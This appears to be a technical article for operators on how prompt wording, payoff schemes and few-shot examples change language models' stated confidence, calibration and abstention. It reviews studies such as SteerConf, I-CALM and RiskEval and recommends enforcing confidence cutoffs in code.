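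Real prompts lower confidence more on some answers than on others, which can be useful. On the counting questions, Zhou and colleagues report that the very cautious prompt alone raised GPT-3.5's AUROC by 29% and lowered its ECE by 16%. With that prompt, answers given 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those given 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time. With the vanilla prompt, the model had given nearly every answer the same confidence, so the cautious prompt brought out a distinction the model could already make. But this is one model on one simple task, and the paper doesn't report ECE and AUROC for the cautious prompt alone on the other question sets.

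### Combining several levels of caution

The full SteerConf method asks each question under all five prompts. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the five confidences, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ the share of the five answers that match the most common one. The combined confidence is

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}.$$

The last factor is 1 if all five confidences are equal and falls as they spread out. This assumes that a confidence is more trustworthy if it changes little when prompts push it up or down. For example, if the confidences are 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree, then $\mu = 0.86$, $\sigma \approx 0.136$ and $\kappa_{\text{ans}} = 0.8$, so $c \approx 0.59$. To choose the final answer, the method finds where $c$ falls between the lowest and highest of the five confidences and uses that position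 to select one of the prompts.

With step-by-step reasoning, the averages over the seven question sets were:

| Model | ECE, vanilla | ECE, SteerConf | AUROC, vanilla | AUROC, SteerConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.298 | 0.126 | 0.562 | 0.751 |
| LLaMA 3 (70B) | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.581 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4 | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.655 | 0.811 |

Much of SteerConf's gain in AUROC comes from asking the question five times rather than from varying the wording. Zhou and colleagues ran a baseline that repeats one prompt five times and measures how consistent the answers are. On the five question sets compared, repetition raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and SteerConf reached 0.754. For LLaMA 3, repetition raised it from 0.565 to 0.652, and SteerConf reached 0.745. Varying the wording thus accounts for about an eighth of the improvement for GPT-3.5 and about half for LLaMA 3.

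The formula can lower the average confidence but not raise it, because both factors that multiply $\mu$ are at most 1. This partly explains the improvement in ECE, since lowering confidence helps overconfident models. Where calibration was already good, it sometimes got worse. For instance, GPT-4's ECE on business ethics rose from 0.061 to 0.093.

This way of choosing the final answer also reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common of the five answers instead raised accuracy to 66.8% and kept ECE almost as low, at 0.129. Majority voting is therefore the better default for an operator who can make five calls per question.

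All three models are now old, and a later test was less favourable. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) applied SteerConf to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Compared with ordinary stated confidence, SteerConf lowered ECE for Mistral and Qwen but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama, and it worsened the Brier score for all three. Miao and Ungar compared confidence with each question's success rate over 50 attempts, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues. Still, their results suggest that the method may not work on a new model.

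### Instructions that hide uncertainty by accident

Operators often ask for short answers to save money and time. In *Phare*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects models' tendency to repeat false stories. They wrote 876 questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical and other misleading articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, although no such plan existed. About half the questions came with a neutral prompt, and the rest with one of several system prompts asking for a brief answer. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply presented the false story as fact.

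Asking for brevity significantly worsened the results of 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, showed no significant change. Dora (2025) suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, an article for Giskard, that rebutting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The models also weren't asked to state their confidence, so the results show that they corrected users less often, not that they claimed to be surer.

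Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the original study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Giskard added some, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a later version. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that these reasoning models were no better than other models at resisting false premises in leading questions, but gives no separate results for short answers.

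The effect of asking for brevity seems to depend on whether the prompt also lets the model express doubt. In Moon's experiment, limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" greatly increased abstention. In Kim and Kang's experiment, asking for only a short guess raised token confidence without changing the answer. A brief format that includes a way to express doubt is probably safer than one that allows only an answer.

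An instruction to always answer removes the option of declining. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 tasks in which the right response was often to say that a question had no answer, ask for clarification, or point out a mistake. In one condition, a harmless system message preceded the task and a suffix followed it. For multiple-choice questions, the suffix was an instruction to pick a letter and not to refuse or "claim insufficient information". For the other tasks, it forbade requests for clarification or stated that a proposed solution was correct.

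Accuracy fell significantly in 8 of the 11 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, from 84.4% to 57.5%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 78.1% to 62.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small Gemma 2 2B changed by at most 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. Other conditions replaced the harmless message with a threat to shut the model down. The suffix was responsible for the drop, because the threat did almost nothing without it.

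With both the threat and the suffix, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones hardly changed. An operator who tests only answerable questions would miss this drop.

Kumar interprets these results as a collapse of the models' ability to recognise what they don't know. A simpler reading is that the models followed the suffix, which ruled out the right response. Kumar didn't ask the models to state their confidence. If asked, they might have given a low number for the letters they were forced to choose.

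There are other reasons for caution. A single independent researcher did the work, and several of the models already have successors. One of the eight drops, Gemma 3 27B's, has a p-value of 0.015, which would not pass the stricter threshold the paper uses elsewhere to account for 11 comparisons. The suffixes were also unusually blunt. Kumar likens them to common instructions such as "always provide an answer" but did not test that wording.

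### Why the number can move on its own

At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns of change in these numbers that accompany one property of the output. They can then test whether the property changes when they add a direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering.

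Miao and Ungar looked for two directions in a model's activations, one that predicted how often the model would solve a given question over repeated attempts and one that predicted its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that stayed below 0.04 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). So the activations contained a good estimate of how likely the model was to succeed, but its stated confidence largely didn't reflect that estimate.

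In a steering experiment, researchers added notes to the prompt that called for 11 different levels of confidence, then compared the activations behind high and low numbers to find a confidence direction. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average confidence on mathematics questions from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. This suggests that cautious wording may change the stated number by moving the activations along the confidence direction, without drawing on the model's estimate of its own success.

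In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) changed the stated confidence of two 3-billion-parameter models without changing any of their answers. They had each model answer first and state its confidence in a second step, and altered ten internal components during the second step only. On questions about obscure facts, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.020 in the other.

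Larger models show a similar separation. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had to either commit to an answer or abstain. Its activations predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one reduced its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. An instruction to be cautious may therefore make a model decline more questions as well as state lower confidence.

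Miao and Ungar improved on a uniform shift by steering the model by a different amount on each question, based on its internal estimate of success. This cut Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033, but it requires access to activations, which providers of closed models don't offer. They also found that when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Operators could try asking for confidence in a separate call, though these results come from small models.

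### Reasoning models

Measurements from the second half of 2026 suggest that reasoning models have the same weakness. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers. Training one model with a reward for good calibration lowered its ECE but didn't raise its AUROC, so an operator has little reason to expect a sentence in the system prompt to do much better.

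*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered models with 32 billion parameters. One direction controlled whether a model kept or reconsidered a proposed answer. Steering along it changed stated confidence by less than 1 point on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering along a separate confidence direction lowered stated confidence by more than 2 points at almost every starting level, but raised it only when it started low, because higher values soon reached the top of the scale. The "very confident" prompt in SteerConf probably met the same limit.

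Instructions about reasoning also affect confidence, but not always in the same direction. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced its average ECE from 0.233 to 0.107, before any wording about caution was added. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used system instructions to set how long models reasoned, and reports that these reasoning budgets induced overconfidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that step-by-step prompts lowered a small Gemma 4 model's ECE on three sets of cause-and-effect questions but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

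### Checking a change of wording

Operators can detect most of these effects by running the same scored questions under the old and new wording, with the same reading protocol, and comparing the results.

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Lower | Same | The tone changed. This helps only if the model was overconfident by more than about half the drop. |
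| Same | Any change | Higher | Confidence now separates right from wrong answers better. |
| Same | Closer to accuracy | Lower | ECE may improve, but the number is less useful for finding errors. |
| Higher | Same | Same | The model solves more questions. Any fall in overconfidence comes from the extra right answers. |
| Lower | Same or higher | Any change | The wording causes errors and hides them. Look for demands to be brief or always to answer. |

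When a new wording changes accuracy, the AUROC values for the old and new wordings are computed from different sets of right and wrong answers. To isolate the effect on confidence, the operator can save the answers produced under the old wording and ask the model to rate its confidence in them under each wording. If the new wording changes how often the model declines, the operator should record coverage and compare AUROC only on questions answered under both wordings.

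Small differences in AUROC between two prompts may be due to chance. With 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.024, so the true value could easily be 0.66 or 0.74. Asking the same questions under both prompts makes the comparison more precise, and repeatedly resampling those questions shows how much the difference varies.

The test set should include unanswerable questions and questions with false premises, and answers to these should be scored as right when they point out the problem. Some questions should state a false claim confidently, because Le Jeune and colleagues found that 10 of the 17 models they tested were worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded sure of them, by up to 15%.

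## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs

SteerConf's prompts raise or lower the confidence a model states. An operator can instead tell the model what a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are worth, so that it abstains when its answer is too likely to be wrong. Experiments have given conflicting results on how well this works. Models often abstain more when the prompt offers a reward for it, but they seldom adjust to the size of the reward or penalty.

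### The rule a rational answerer follows

Suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong answer loses $b$ points and an abstention earns $r$ points. If the chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $qa - (1-q)b$ on average. This is at least as good as abstaining when

$$q \ge \frac{b+r}{a+b}.$$

An ordinary exam has $a = 1$ and $b = r = 0$, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing models this way teaches them to guess. It proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the prompt, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. Putting $a = 1$, $b = t/(1-t)$ and $r = 0$ into the formula gives a threshold of $t$. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 0.75 and 9 points for a target of 0.9.

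Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The confidence threshold for answering is therefore $(1+0.4)/(1+1) = 0.7$. Adding the same number to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change this threshold. For example, subtracting 0.4 and then dividing by 0.6 turns the payoffs into 1, −2.33 and 0. A rational answerer would behave the same way under both versions, but a language model may not.

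The threshold applies to each question, whereas selective error is an average over all the answers given. If the chances of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that answered only above 0.75 would be right 87.5% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would be enough to keep selective error at 25%. Both figures assume that the model's confidence matches its actual chance of being right. An overconfident model will answer too often even if it follows the rule perfectly.

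### Permission, payoffs and principles

The I-CALM system prompt lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The user's message gives the payoffs and asks for a confidence between 0 and 1. Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with simpler ones on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects.

Their two-stage test, in which the model must give its best guess after every "I don't know", shows whether it declined the right questions. Let $E$ be the share of wrong answers that the model withheld and $K$ the share of right answers that it kept. Then

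$$J = E + K - 1$$

is 0 if the model abstains at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer and no right ones.

The results for GPT-5 mini are below. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to every method, whether or not the prompt mentioned them.

| Method | Coverage | Selective error | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept | J | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.970 | 0.533 | 5% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
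| Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.290 | 0.220 | 88% | 47% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.355 | 64% | 81% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.323 | 66% | 82% | 0.48 | 0.37 |

I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better than simple permission did and kept far more of the right answers. But a model that declined every question would score 0.40 points per question, more than I-CALM did. Answering scores higher than abstaining only if the answers are right more than 70% of the time on average, and under I-CALM they were right 64.5% of the time. So GPT-5 mini did not follow the rule that the point values imply, because it either applied a lower threshold or overestimated its chances. Simple permission scored highest, although that prompt didn't mention point values. If abstaining were worth nothing to the operator, the two prompts would be almost tied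 at 0.16 points per question.

In the last row of the table, the model doesn't decide whether to answer. Zong and colleagues asked it for an answer and a confidence without mentioning payoffs or principles, ranked all the answers by confidence, and kept the top 56.4% to match I-CALM's coverage. For GPT-5 mini, this did better than I-CALM, although I-CALM's confidence values were better calibrated (its ECE over all questions was 0.104, compared with 0.172).

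I-CALM beat the cutoff on the other two models, raising $J$ from 0.33 to 0.38 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.28 to 0.49 with the much older Llama 3 8B. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the cutoff, but this averages an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

Permission to say "I don't know" had very different effects on the three models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions, Gemini 70% and Llama 0.2%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a similar difference on multiple-choice questions. The prompt told models to choose an extra option, "5", if no answer was clearly correct, because it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and Gemma 3 27B at about 38%, so the same instruction can set a much stricter threshold in one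 model than in another. Confidence here is token confidence, corrected on separate questions and measured without the option to abstain.

### What each part of I-CALM contributes

To find out which parts mattered, Zong and colleagues removed them one at a time for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective error | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
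| Without principles | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Without the request for confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Without the payoffs or the principles, the model answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Removing the request for confidence made it decline three quarters of the questions. The payoffs and principles alone then did worse on both coverage and selective error than simply permitting the model to decline. Zong and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence helps the model assess itself and so prevents needless abstention. Alternatively, giving a low number may let the model express doubt without declining. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

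Each principle also worked on its own, though less well than all of them together, lowering selective error from 0.418 to between 0.365 and 0.395. The principle about not assuming things without evidence had the largest effect, but it also raised the error rate with forced guesses included from 0.555 to 0.614. An operator who uses those guesses, for example to suggest leads to a human, should check their accuracy too.

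Changing the payoffs had a surprisingly small effect. These results are for GPT-5 mini without the principles:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Rational threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | not mentioned | 0 | 87.8% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% |
| +1 | −1 | not mentioned | 0.5 | 84.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% |
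| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 69.4% |

Adding a reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut coverage by 11 to 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 cut coverage by only another 3 or 4 points, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. The model answered more questions with a threshold of 0.8 and no penalty than with a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 1. It seems to have reacted to the presence of a reward and a penalty without calculating what they implied. In an extreme case, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so answering could never score higher than abstaining. GPT-5 mini still answered two thirds of the questions it could get right.

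### Penalties that change almost nothing

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty by itself in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* In their RiskEval framework, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses between 0.1 and 100 points, so the rational threshold for answering runs from 0.09 to 0.99. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

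The penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, as it should, because the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. But the models didn't follow that confidence when deciding whether to answer. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, well below the threshold for answering, but still answered most questions. Its choices matched the rule on only 26% of questions.

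Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, keeping an answer if its stated confidence reached the threshold and otherwise counting it as an abstention. The scores below are for GPT-5 mini, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. They divided each score by 1 plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties.

| Question set | Model decides | Rule applied outside | Always abstaining |
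|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0 |

Applying the rule outside the model helped on all three sets, and it helped all ten models on the two harder ones. It hurt only GPT-5 nano on GSM8K, where stated confidence was lower than accuracy and the rule discarded right answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, every model still scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better. Enforcing a threshold makes decisions follow the stated confidence but doesn't correct that confidence, and GPT-5 mini's had an ECE of 0.58 on those questions.

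### Stating the threshold outright

A prompt can also give the threshold directly, so the model doesn't need to calculate it from payoffs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The prompt told the model to choose an answer, privately rate its chance of being right, and give the answer only if that chance was above $T$ per cent. Otherwise it was to reply "5", which meant asking another model for advice. $T$ ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

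GPT-4o abstained more often as the instructed threshold $T$ rose. $T$ and the model's own confidence affected the decision to abstain about equally, and both had far more effect than the difficulty of the question. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for each 10-point increase in $T$.

The model didn't follow the number literally, however. Let $C$ be its confidence in per cent. According to a curve fitted to the results, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

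$$T \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6.$$

If the model followed the instruction exactly, the balance point would be $T = C$. Instead, at a confidence of 80%, the balance point was a threshold of about 46%. Solving the equation for $C$ shows that when told to answer above 70%, the model behaved as if the threshold were about 93%. The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual, so the model sometimes answered well below that level and sometimes declined well above it.

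Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase in the main experiment. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but an operator's first wording may not work.

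### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | I-CALM | RiskEval | Instructed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states | Payoffs | Payoffs | A threshold |
| Abstaining earns | 0.4 points | 0 points | No points mentioned |
| Questions | Short factual questions | Expert exam, science, mathematics | Facts, with four options |
| Reply | Answer and confidence, with a best guess after "I don't know" | Free text and confidence, or "ABSTAIN" | One digit |
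| Result | More abstention, with little effect of payoff size | Almost no change | Abstention rises with the threshold |

The first two experiments don't really conflict on the effect of payoff size. In Zong and colleagues' tests without a reward for abstaining, adding a 1-point penalty lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage only from 87.8% to 84.8%, which fits RiskEval's flat results. The disagreement is about why I-CALM increased abstention at all.

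A reward for abstaining explains part of the difference. Zong and colleagues showed its effect by adding the reward and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. But their version without a reward left abstention out of the scoring, whereas RiskEval listed it at 0 points. The increase in abstention might come from mentioning it among the payoffs, from rewarding it, or from both. The effect also depends on the model. Adding the reward lowered Llama's coverage from 93% to 78%, but Gemini's only from 85% to 84%. The principles had a much larger effect on Gemini than the reward did, lowering its coverage to 71%.

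Question difficulty doesn't explain much by itself. RiskEval's abstention rates were flat on all three question sets, although GPT-5 mini was far more accurate on the graduate science questions than on Humanity's Last Exam. Still, harder questions can make the problem worse. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered 74% of SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and got 87% of those answers wrong. It answered 56% of the easier PopQA. A model may also be less likely to decline after working through a problem than when it fails to recall a fact, but this is conjecture, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of question under the same prompt.

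Two studies give direct evidence that the reply format affects how often models abstain. Moon's small models abstained much more often when the prompt restricted them to an answer or "I abstain", and GPT-5 mini abstained much more often when Zong and colleagues stopped asking for its confidence. RiskEval's prompts asked for a confidence and told the model to "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged abstention, though a second version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough gave almost the same results. I-CALM's format may make abstention easier, since the model can say "I don't know" and still give its guess, but no experiment has tested this by removing only the guess.

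Stating the threshold outright may have helped GPT-4o, but Gemma's response to the original wording shows that this isn't enough in general. Isolating the effect would require giving the same model the same questions, once with a penalty of 3 points and once with a threshold of 75%, which none of these studies did.

The choice of model clearly matters, but it can't easily explain the difference between I-CALM and RiskEval, because both report results for GPT-5 mini. The settings may have differed, since Zong and colleagues set the reasoning effort to the minimum and Wang and colleagues don't report theirs. The I-CALM appendix also lists the identifier "openai/gpt-5.5" beside GPT-5 mini, so there is some doubt about which model produced those results.

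### Training models to follow a target

A model may ignore a stated confidence target because its training never rewarded it for following one. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow targets $t$ between 0 and 0.9, using a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers. Other researchers had earlier tried the same penalty and failed, which He and colleagues attribute to a step in the training algorithm.

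That algorithm samples several responses to one question, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four are abstentions. With a target of 0.5, each wrong answer gets −1 and each abstention gets 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the rewards become −1 and 1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5, and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the rewards again become −1 and 1. The size of the penalty cancels out whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, and most groups contained one or two.

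He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually shrank both the rewards and the penalties for high targets. By the end of training, a wrong answer at a target of 0.9 lost 0.9 points instead of 9, and a right answer earned 0.1 points instead of 1. The ratio was unchanged, so the rational threshold was still 0.9.

The method worked, though not perfectly. Averaged over eight question sets, a 4-billion-parameter model raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49% as the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, and a 30-billion-parameter model did little better. Neither model lost much accuracy when it had to answer every question.

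For comparison, He and colleagues trained three models from the Qwen3 4B base model without this method. One was trained with rewards for right answers only, one with a fixed penalty, and one with the earlier method for learning targets. All three were explicitly told to answer only if they were at least $t$ confident, but their abstention rates hardly changed with $t$. These results suggest that ordinary training for accuracy doesn't teach a model to follow a confidence target, though they don't show how commercial chat models would respond.

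Another comparison supports making the decision in code. He and colleagues also trained models to state calibrated confidence, then applied the target as a cutoff on that confidence outside the model. Pooled over all questions, this earned more points than their own method, in which the model follows the target directly, with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but fewer with the 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 against 0.261). Their method also gives finer control. On competition mathematics, their model responded to steps of 0.01, whereas the other model stated its confidence only in tenths.

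### Instructing the model or enforcing the threshold in code

An operator who needs a particular threshold should normally enforce it in code. The operator prompts the model for an answer and a confidence on every query, and the software withholds answers whose confidence is below a cutoff. The operator can then change the cutoff without changing the prompt, and the same confidence always leads to the same decision at a given cutoff. If the prompt allows "I don't know", it should still request a best guess and a confidence, so that the operator can see what the model would have answered.

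The cutoff should come from scored answers, because stated confidence is often too high. For example, suppose the payoffs are those of I-CALM, so answering pays only above a 70% chance of being right, and 1,000 scored answers have these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Points per answer if shown | Points if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
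| 0.90 | 300 | 72% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 30% | −0.40 | 0.40 |

A cutoff of 0.7, taken directly from the formula, shows the first three groups and earns 496 points. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 shows only the first two groups, increases the score to 556, and lowers selective error from 25% to 19%. A small sample can make a cutoff look better than it is, so the operator should check the choice on new questions. Proving a limit on selective error also requires a formal statistical test.

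Instructions are the better choice when code can't make the decision. If the user sees the reply as the model writes it, for example, the software can't withhold text that has already appeared. Instructions may also be better for long replies, where one doubtful claim is no reason to withhold the rest, though these experiments tested only questions with a single answer to check. They can also help when the model's stated confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones, as it did for Llama 3 8B.

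In that case, the operator should start by permitting the model to say "I don't know", then try adding a reward for abstaining, a few principles and a request for confidence. Including these parts probably matters more than the exact payoffs. To test whether a model follows a numerical target, the operator can send it the same scored questions with targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If coverage hardly changes, the target isn't controlling the model's decisions, and the operator should judge the prompt only by the coverage and selective error it produces.

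## Choosing the few-shot examples

A candidate prompt also includes few-shot examples, which affect both the answers and the model's confidence in them, sometimes in opposite directions. Most experiments on this use classification tasks, where the model picks a label such as "Positive" or "Negative" and its confidence is the token confidence of that label. Less is known about examples for longer answers.

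### The mix and order of labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled by sentiment and asked it to label new ones. With one negative example followed by one positive, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled 88.5% of the new reviews correctly. Swapping the two examples cut its accuracy to 51.3%, little better than guessing. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

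GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were frequent in the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so the last label had more effect than the most frequent one. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only 24.7% of the correct answers appeared there. When it sorted entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book", the more common word, 11 times as often as "artist".

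To estimate the combined bias, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for the empty input. Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative. The corrected scores are

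$$\frac{0.55}{0.618} \approx 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.45}{0.382} \approx 1.18,$$

so the answer changes to negative. In effect, the correction raises the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

With four examples, it raised the small model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made little difference to the large model on film reviews, where accuracy was already 93.6%.

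Contextual calibration changes which label the model chooses, but that label's probability may still be too high or too low. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the method isn't designed to make confidence match accuracy. The correction is also specific to one prompt. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, found that the best threshold differed between prompts and between models. Their method estimates the threshold from a set of unlabelled queries instead of an empty input, and was on average 6 percentage points more accurate than contextual calibration.

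These models are obsolete, and the bias towards recent labels doesn't hold for all newer ones. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, added single examples to fixed prompts and found that Qwen2.5 models tended to avoid the label they had just seen. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will favor the last example's label or that it will avoid it.

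An example's influence also depended on how unexpected its label was. Tan and colleagues measured this as surprise, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the label just before reading it. A label with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has 2.3. On four two-label tasks, examples with more surprising labels shifted later predictions further towards those labels. So if a model chooses "Positive" too often, the most useful examples to add are probably negative ones that it gets wrong.

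Averaging predictions over several example orders also reduces the influence of order. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) averaged the label probabilities from five random orders of the same examples. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this lowered the mean ECE over eight tasks from 0.257 to 0.214, but required five calls per query. Software can also search for a good set of examples and a good order, for example with the order-dependent confidence score in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026).

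### How many examples

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-30B different numbers of examples and measured its accuracy and ECE. The table shows results for film reviews, which have two labels, and Commonsense QA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options.

| Examples | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: ECE | Commonsense QA: accuracy | Commonsense QA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 0.356 | 0.048 |
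| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.589 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.608 | 0.290 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.644 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.653 | 0.289 |

ECE alone can make giving no examples look better than it is. By that measure, no examples did about as well as eight on the reviews and far better on Commonsense QA. But on the reviews, the model without examples did little better than guessing, and its ECE was low only because its confidence was low too. The Brier score shows the difference. If a model has the same confidence in every answer, as with prompts A and B in the earlier example, its Brier score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy) plus the square of ECE. For the reviews, this gives 0.245 with no examples, 0.092 with one and 0.041 with eight. The first example was therefore a large improvement, even though it doubled ECE. These figures are rough because real confidence varies between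 answers.

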